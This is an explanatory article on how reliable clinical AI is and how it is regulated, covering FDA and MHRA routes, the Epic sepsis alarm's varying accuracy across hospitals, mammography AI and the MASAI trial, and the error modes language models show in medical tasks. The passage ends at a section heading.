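# Limits on the clinical use of AI: reliability, patient traceability and monitoring after release

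## Where AI is used in medicine and what it would take to trust it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that learns patterns from past data, such as scans, patient records or ordinary text, and applies them to a new patient or question. It is already part of routine care. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), it helps clinicians spot strokes and skin cancers early, and voice tools save them time, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), an announcement from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator. The question now, according to *Regulating AI in healthcare*, a 2026 editorial in *The BMJ*, is what must be true before staff and patients can trust such software.

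### Four kinds of system

Image readers analyse a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide. For example, when a patient arrives at an emergency department with a drooping face, the software can mark a suspected stroke on a CT scan of the head so that a radiologist looks at it sooner. These products have the longest record. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI devices it has allowed on the market starts in 1995, and most entries are in radiology, cardiology or neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

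Risk predictors use a patient's record to calculate how likely some event is. A familiar example is the sepsis alarm, which estimates the chance that a patient on a ward is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a set level.

Language models produce text in response to text. People meet them in medicine mainly as chatbots, which might answer a parent who types in a child's symptoms, and as AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to correct. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that an older program that finds lung cancer on a CT scan cannot find breast cancer on a mammogram or summarise a conversation. A language model, however, will attempt hundreds of tasks, far more than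 its developer can test one by one.

AI agents can take actions, such as renewing a patient's blood-pressure prescription without a doctor's visit. Utah already lets software renew some prescriptions. An agent's output can therefore affect a patient without anyone reviewing it first.

An AI scribe can become a different kind of product if its maker adds a button that suggests diagnoses, and then lets the software order the tests. The change may take only one update, since the underlying language model could do much of this from the start.

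### How a product reaches patients

Whether a regulator examines a product depends largely on its intended use, meaning the task, patients and users that the maker claims for it and the regulator accepts. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA's guidance on AI scribes, describes two scribes that work identically but are classified differently because of their makers' claims. One maker promises only a summary of the conversation, so its product falls outside medical device law. The other advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", which makes it a medical device. A general disclaimer does not change this if the maker implies a medical use elsewhere, such as in a sales presentation.

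The US FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For the highest class, the maker normally needs premarket approval, which requires independent proof that the device is safe and effective. Most AI products take a lighter route, the 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A separate route, De Novo, serves novel products of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. Researchers who classified the FDA's list up to the end of 2025 found that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices (96%) had come through the 510(k), according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

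The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the equivalence standard as comparative, and the agency asks for clinical data only "as appropriate". A maker can therefore get clearance without a trial showing that patients do better with its device.

In the European Union, the maker puts a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets EU law. For most devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, the maker can do this alone. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify devices, has to agree. Britain runs a parallel scheme with its own mark. Many makers of AI products there declare them to be Class I themselves, so regulators know little about the products' risks and benefits, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The article, from the health technology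 news site HTN, summarises the report of an independent commission that the MHRA set up in 2025.

Much medical software never enters these routes. US law excludes programs for hospital administration, general wellness and electronic records, as well as some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that advisory software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse images or signals from the body, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

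Software that reads medical images always fails these tests. So does a sepsis alarm, because a nurse answering an urgent alert has no time to review anything. In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test can avoid enforcement, but the FDA regulates the same program as a device if it predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

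AI scribes mostly fall outside device law too. The MHRA confirmed in July 2026 that software is not a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests billing and record codes for a clinician to review. The FDA has signalled that it regards some documentation software as administrative support, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), though the full extent of that view remains unclear. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for British doctors, objects to the MHRA's position. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, it argues that a scribe which chooses what to put in a summary is already judging what matters clinically, whatever its maker calls it. The objection has force because a doctor who opens the record a month later sees only what the software kept.

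As of September 2026, none of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-based medical devices used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and scribes, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Doctors and patients in the United States who use such tools for medical questions are therefore doing so without FDA authorisation for that purpose. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices, including after release.

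### Approval compared with a doctor's training

Doctors go through several stages of assessment. Medical students sit multiple-choice papers, then examinations with actors who play patients, and then treat real patients under supervision. US hospitals keep reviewing the practice of the doctors they appoint. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues match each stage to a way of testing AI. Question sets with fixed answers correspond to the written papers, graded conversations to the examinations with actors, and monitoring after release to the hospital's continuing review. They say the field is now heading towards this last stage, which implies that it has not yet reached it.

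Device law developed around a different approach. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally has to file again unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for the change. Manufacturers must also report injuries and malfunctions for as long as they sell the product, but those reports depend on somebody noticing a failure, whereas a hospital that reviews a surgeon's results looks at the routine cases as well.

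Comparing AI with doctors has limits, because the two differ in how they can be tested and how far their errors spread. A developer can test software on ten thousand stored cases overnight, which no examiner could ask of a trainee. But a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a fault in a software update can appear on the same day in every hospital that installs it.

### Four measures of performance

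Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of them with sepsis, and switches on a sepsis alarm.

- Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags. If the alarm flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis, its sensitivity is 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the illness whom the test leaves unflagged. If the alarm stays silent for 882 of the other 980 patients, its specificity is 90%.
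- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact ill. The alarm has flagged 16 patients rightly and 98 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 have the event.

Manufacturers often lead with sensitivity and specificity, but the example shows why a buyer needs more. If the same alarm, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 80 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 47%. Nurses there answer about one false alarm for each true one, compared with about six at the first hospital. A model can also be poorly calibrated even when it ranks patients in the right order. If it states every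 risk at twice its true size, a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will treat patients whose true risk is just over 5%.

These measures work poorly for free text such as a discharge letter, because there is no single correct way to write one. An expert or a second AI system working from a written marking scheme has to grade the letter.

### The argument for limits

The case for restricting clinical AI is a chain of claims, and the people who defend it do not all defend every link.

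1. Good test results do not establish reliability in care. In small trials the protocol may fix staffing levels and how staff keep records, and *Regulating AI in healthcare* contrasts those conditions with a busy hospital. A model that did well at one hospital may also do worse at the next, where patients and data differ, as Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, an article in the trade magazine *PharmaTimes*, writes.
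2. A clinician's check does not remove the remaining errors. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias, and the FDA holds that it grows when a decision is urgent. Critics of the British ruling on scribes add that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody trained them to assess, according to The BMJ's *AI scribes*. American provider groups have told the FDA that makers are better placed to evaluate generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports. Those groups would also prefer that somebody else carried the blame, though this does not make them wrong.
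3. Staff can correct harm only if they can find the patients it reached. Imagine that an update causes a scribe to drop drug allergies from its notes for three weeks. Before anyone can telephone the patients, someone must know which notes the faulty version drafted.
4. A hospital can stop a decline only if someone is measuring. Harvey warns that a fall in performance can go unnoticed for months, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints and serious incidents will be enough to reveal one. If the alarm that caught 16 sepsis patients in 20 now catches 12, each extra miss looks like an ordinary hard case.
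5. Until makers and hospitals meet these conditions, use should be narrow and supervised. The British commission's version is a staged authorisation that it likens to a learner driver's L-plates.

The claims about tracing patients and measuring decline are nearly self-evident, and the dispute is over how many hospitals can do either. The claims about test results and clinicians' checks are empirical and could be false for a particular product. They also depend on each other, because if doctors caught every error, a model that performed poorly on a new ward would waste their time but do little other harm. The legal exemptions for scribes and advisory software assume that doctors catch nearly every error, so evidence that they don't would also weaken the case for the exemptions.

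The conclusion needs one more premise, that waiting harms fewer patients than it protects.

### What delay costs

Opponents of tight limits dispute that premise by pointing to the failings of ordinary care. When two physicians rate the same AI answer, their ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more, according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, who note that doctors varied widely in diagnosing pneumonia, breast cancer and psychiatric illness long before AI. Opponents argue that requiring near-perfect software would hold it to a standard that no clinic meets. However, disagreement among doctors does not show that software does better, and it makes the question harder to settle because researchers often score software against doctors' verdicts.

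Delaying useful devices also harms patients, though that harm is harder to count. The FDA warns that more oversight than a device needs can keep patients waiting and pull its staff away from riskier products. It adds that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices of all kinds face a serious or moderate recall in a year. That figure is more reassuring for hardware that breaks visibly than for software whose errors may go unnoticed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules can err in either direction and still delay useful tools. The British commission found that current rules make it hard for makers to update a model promptly, even when the update would keep it accurate.

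Some people who want firmer rules also want faster adoption, and think regulation would help bring it about. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, blames gaps in regulation for the fact that AI has not yet fulfilled its potential. The Royal College of Physicians fears that a scandal over lightly regulated AI scribes would lead to a much harsher correction later.

The harm done by a delay depends on what care the patient would get instead. Another year of testing an AI image reader may do very little harm at a hospital with a stroke radiologist on duty all night. But if a hospital's scans go unread until morning, some patients could lose their speech or the use of an arm because of that delay, provided that the software works as well there as it did in the test.

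## Why test results may not hold in a new hospital

A published accuracy figure measures how a model performed on one set of patients, whose scans came from particular machines and whose diagnoses came from particular records. Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Researchers call it drift when the difference develops over time. Some shifts leave the model's ranking of patients intact but make its alarm threshold too high or too low, which a hospital can largely correct by adjusting the threshold. In other cases, the model has learned to detect something other than the disease, and adjusting the threshold does not help.

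### Fewer ill patients, more false alarms

The sepsis alarm in the earlier example was right less often in the hospital with fewer septic patients, and this problem gets worse as the illness gets rarer. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used in two clinics, one where 10% of patients are ill and one where 1% are.

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic where 10% are ill | Clinic where 1% are ill |
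|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

At the second clinic, eleven of every twelve flagged patients are healthy. To bring that share back down to 50%, the clinic would need a test that flags only 9 of its 990 healthy patients, a specificity of about 99.1%.

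Researchers often choose the mix of patients in a test themselves, so the share who are ill may not match a hospital's. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Of the 368 with study details, 63 relied on case-control studies, in which researchers pick a number of ill people and a number of healthy ones. The positive predictive value from such a sample depends on those numbers, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from it about their own clinic.

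### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals also differ in ways that change sensitivity and specificity, and the best-documented case is a sepsis alarm. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

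In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%). About one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis. To see what the alarm added to ordinary care, the researchers also counted the septic patients it flagged whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, and found 183.

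The team traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the labels, meaning the record of who had sepsis and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had taken its cases from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what doctors did. It can score well by giving a high risk to patients whom doctors are already treating, when an alert is no longer useful. When the Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, objected to Epic's definition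 of sepsis but did not think the company had made an error of analysis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

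The differences among the four systems matter as much as the improvement. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold. The model did worst at the two systems that each consisted of a single large referral hospital. Patients there are sicker, and more of them develop sepsis after days on a ward, when it is harder to tell apart from their other illnesses. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the original version also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

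The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common the illness is. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four, 0.92, but only 1.8% of the visits in its analysis involved sepsis, and 20% of its alarms were right. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85, but sepsis was more than three times as common, and 26% of alarms were right.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get blood counts, which affects when they can use the new model. Epic advises against using its scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count has come back. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers left these patients out, as Epic's advice implies. Counting them as misses would have lowered the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, though some of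 these patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alarm.

The second version's measured accuracy still depends on how sepsis is defined, and there is more than one respectable definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in shadow mode, meaning on live cases without showing staff the output. The same predictions were scored against three common definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition that counted 5,832 septic patients, 0.85 under the one that counted 3,881 and 0.94 under the one that counted 2,366. Under the definition with the most cases, dropping scores that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference. Dropping those that came after the first order for lactate, a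 blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. So the new model mostly does not depend on treatment that has already begun, but some of its accuracy still comes from scores made after a doctor has become suspicious.

A hospital can also get very different results from the same data depending on what it counts as a prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system in Massachusetts, using the version of the model without local tuning. The usual method takes each patient's highest score and gave an AUC of 0.86. Judging the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The usual method gives a higher AUC partly because patients without sepsis tend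 to go home sooner and so have less time to set off a false alarm. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53. Score-by-score results were much better in the four-system study and the one at Mass General Brigham, both of which used tuned versions, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 over the next few hours, but the studies' methods differ too much to attribute the whole difference to tuning.

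None of these three studies measured whether the alarm helped patients to survive.

### Changes in practice

A model can also go wrong in the hospital that tuned it. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, hospitals cancelled planned surgery and filled with people who had fever and failing lungs. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off the original Epic alarm each day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alarm after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the additional alerts must have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. But many hospitals had designed their response to the alarm around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt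 the wrong response.

Software can change the clinical practice that its test results depend on. The clinical definition in the four-system study counts a patient as septic only if someone has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore contribute to the patient being counted as septic, which makes the alarm look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that sepsis rates did not change when the new version went live. However, all four systems had already been using the old alarm, so this does not show what happens when a hospital gets its first one.

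### Different scanners

For AI that reads medical images, the important change in a new hospital is often the imaging machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history. With the same threshold for all three makes, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images. It failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips machines, but only 2 of 62 on Siemens.

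An executive at the software's maker told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Giving each machine its own threshold cut the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the software still missed 8 of the 33 cancers in the Philips images. Adjusting the thresholds therefore solved only part of the problem, and the researchers suggest that some machines may have to be used without AI.

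Google's software for reading mammograms had a milder version of the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) first reports a test on the mammograms of 115,973 women whom the NHS screened in 2015 and 2016. The software found 54% of the cancers detected over the next 39 months, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each case, and raised only slightly more false alarms. In 2023 the team ran it at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. At the two screening services involved, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the radiologists.

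The system ranked the old and new mammograms equally well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. But the team had set the threshold on images from 2016, and by 2023 both the machines and the women being screened had changed. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A buyer who looked only at AUC would have missed the problem, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

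Other software has performed better. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation on 275,900 past mammograms, found that one radiologist plus AI did at least as well as two radiologists for every make of machine and every site. A radiologist still read every image, so a weakness in the AI on one machine would have done less harm than in the Swiss simulation, where the AI worked alone.

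### Shortcuts

A model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason is hard to spot. Radiographers X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine and walking patients upright in the radiology department. A model that learns to recognise portable scans can therefore predict serious lung disease well without learning what the disease looks like. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that models for finding COVID-19 on chest X-rays came to rely on chest drains, patient position and the fonts that different hospitals use to label their images. *RoentMod* adds age, sex and body size, which a model can estimate from an X-ray and use as proxies for disease.

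The standard precaution of holding back some images for testing does not catch a model that relies on a shortcut, such as the fonts on the images, if the test images come from the same hospitals and have the same fonts. Testing on images from elsewhere may expose the shortcut. Covering part of the image may also expose it, because a network that still gives the right diagnosis when the relevant area is hidden must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports an experiment of this kind, which gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. In models for glaucoma, the accuracy figures gave no sign of a shortcut, even though one could be there. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a model's output, are not a reliable check either, since the model may be using the wrong feature in the right area.

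Changing the decision threshold does not fix a model of this type. It needs different training data, and the hospital that buys it usually cannot check for the problem because it has no access to the original data.

### How many devices have trials behind them

The remedy for most of these problems is to try the software on new patients in ordinary care and track how they do. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for such trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. The main outcome was something patients would care about, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, for three of the 34, and diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes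 for 28. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and had three trials.

The figure of 34 is almost certainly too low. The researchers used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of each device, so they would miss any trial that a summary did not mention, including one that started after clearance. Some summaries were not available in full, and the researchers did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, the medical literature database, for papers that matched a device's name with words such as "mortality", but this could miss a paper that used another name for the product. None of the 34 trials took place solely in one country outside the United States, so the largest trial of AI in breast screening is not among them. On the other hand, the 34 include four trials that the review classes as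 retrospective, though it set out to count prospective ones.

Other counts are higher. A study of 521 FDA-authorised devices found that 148 had prospective validation, 22 (about 4%) had a randomised trial, and 226 had no published clinical data, according to Medical Xpress (2024). This does not contradict the figure of three, because a randomised trial may measure only accuracy.

The review did not compare AI with ordinary devices, so it can't show whether AI is worse than the rest of a system that seldom requires trials. A missing trial also doesn't show that a product fails, as ASCO AI in Oncology points out in *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026). The count supports only the narrower conclusion that, for most of these products, hospitals have no public evidence about patients' health.

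### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

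Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The final results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive, and a high rate means that screening is missing cancers.

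| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University and the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026), both lead with a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which the trial did not establish.

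The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The published numbers imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and those 80 extra cancers account for most of the gain. Catching some of them early will have spared women harsher treatment, but others may never have caused problems, and two years of follow-up can't separate the two. The AI group had fewer large and aggressive tumours among its interval cancers, which suggests that the extra detections were useful, though the researchers present those counts as descriptive.

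Still, in this randomised trial of over 100,000 women, AI nearly halved the reading workload, and screening with it missed no more cancers than the trial's margin allowed. None of the sepsis alarms discussed above has comparable evidence.

Much of the reason is probably the software's limited role in the trial. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so if the scores had been too low on some machine, a few women would have had one reader instead of two. Randomisation also avoided several of the problems above, because both groups came from the same population in the same months, and any change in patients or practice affected them equally. A diagnosis of breast cancer is also much more definite than one of sepsis.

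As of early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A Stockholm study of a different product gives some support. AuntMinnie also reports that in this study, where radiologists and AI read the same mammograms from 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI was comparable to two radiologists. Both studies are Swedish and compare AI with double reading. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save, and MASAI can't show what AI would add there. MASAI also tested only version 1.7.0 of one product, and its final results came more than three years after the last woman enrolled.

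Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls the bar for adoption "rather low" because, in principle, it is a matter of connecting the software to existing IT systems. Many Swedish regions have begun adopting it. The Swiss and London results suggest that a service with different machines should also run the software silently on its own mammograms first. The London team found that its threshold was wrong after only about two weeks of doing this.

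## How language models go wrong in medical tasks

The AI's scores in the Swedish screening trial could be checked against later diagnoses, but a language model's text can contain errors that changing a threshold will not correct. Researchers who test language models on medical tasks keep finding the same five failures. The models have also improved quickly, and their makers replace them every few months, so a failure rate means little without the model's name and the test date.

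### Five failures

Language models sometimes invent content. Suppose a man sees his GP about a sore knee, and the AI scribe's draft note records a clear chest and normal heart sounds, although the GP never listened to his chest. A colleague who reads the note later will believe that somebody examined his chest. The model can make this error because it produces text that is likely to come next, and those findings appear in many notes.

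Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted invented sentences in notes that GPT-4 drafted from consultations. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a British company that makes software for drafting clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and marked 1.47% as invented. They judged 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

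Omissions are harder to notice, because incomplete advice reads as smoothly as complete advice. A chatbot might name the right antibiotic for a woman's bladder infection but not tell her to come back if she develops a fever and back pain, which are signs that the infection may have reached her kidneys. In the scribe study, the notes left out relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and the clinicians rated about a sixth of these omissions as serious. By changing the prompts, the team reduced serious errors to below the published rates for human note-takers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models have since replaced it.

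How much a model leaves out also depends on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark, rates the harm from omissions in an answer on a scale of 0 (none) to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in five of the ten scenarios in one group. But in a scenario from the harm-reduction group, it averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini and Claude Opus each averaged 0.2 or less.

A model can also give different answers to the same case, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the most likely options. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, described the same asthma attack to five models 25 times each and asked for a single letter showing how urgently the patient needed care. Gemini 3 Flash chose the emergency department 6 times and GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6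 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time. A patient who asked Gemini once would not have seen this variation.

Small changes in wording can also alter a chatbot's advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes two people who sent a chatbot very similar accounts of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

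Details that should make no difference can change a chatbot's response. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health version of OpenAI's chatbot on a patient who was thinking of suicide and had a method in mind. The chatbot displayed its crisis message in all 16 runs when the patient gave only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the patient also gave vital signs and test results. For another suicidal patient, the message appeared more often with the vital signs and test results (16 of 16 runs) than without them (7 of 16).

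Finally, a model may not ask for information it needs. If a woman with a painful calf asks whether she has pulled a muscle, a doctor would ask whether the leg is swollen and whether she has just been on a long flight, because she might have a blood clot. A chatbot that explains how to rest a pulled muscle without asking these questions could miss the clot. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the person's first message left out relevant facts in 16 of them. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Newer models differ widely in how often they ask. In Fraile Navarro's tests, Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its prose answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17%.

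### Why examination scores miss these failures

A model can have all five failures and still do extremely well in a medical licensing exam, because the format rarely exposes them. Multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, so the model can't invent a drug or leave out the last step of a treatment plan. Each question gives all the necessary facts in medical terms, so the model doesn't have to ask a patient for information or interpret lay language. Examiners normally use one wording per question, so the exam doesn't test whether rewording it would change the model's answer.

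An average score also hides inconsistency. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right has the same expected score as a model that gets every question right nine times out of ten. A hospital could avoid using the first model on the subjects it fails on, but the second could fail on any patient.

Bean and colleagues checked whether models' exam scores predicted how well people did when using them. They took 236 questions matching the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding scenario right.

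Examination scores can also be too high because the model was trained on the questions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, showed how large this effect can be by training a small medical model on the public cases in their benchmark. It then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern.

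### The public and the chatbot

Bean and colleagues ran a study with 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

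Language models that received the full medical scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people who used the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

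The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably because participants had not told them enough. Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants finally listed.

The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Real patients know more about their own symptoms, care more about the answer, and may be frightened and in pain. All three models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to get higher benchmark scores but say it is unclear whether users will benefit, since the models they tested already did the task well on their own.

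### The ChatGPT Health test

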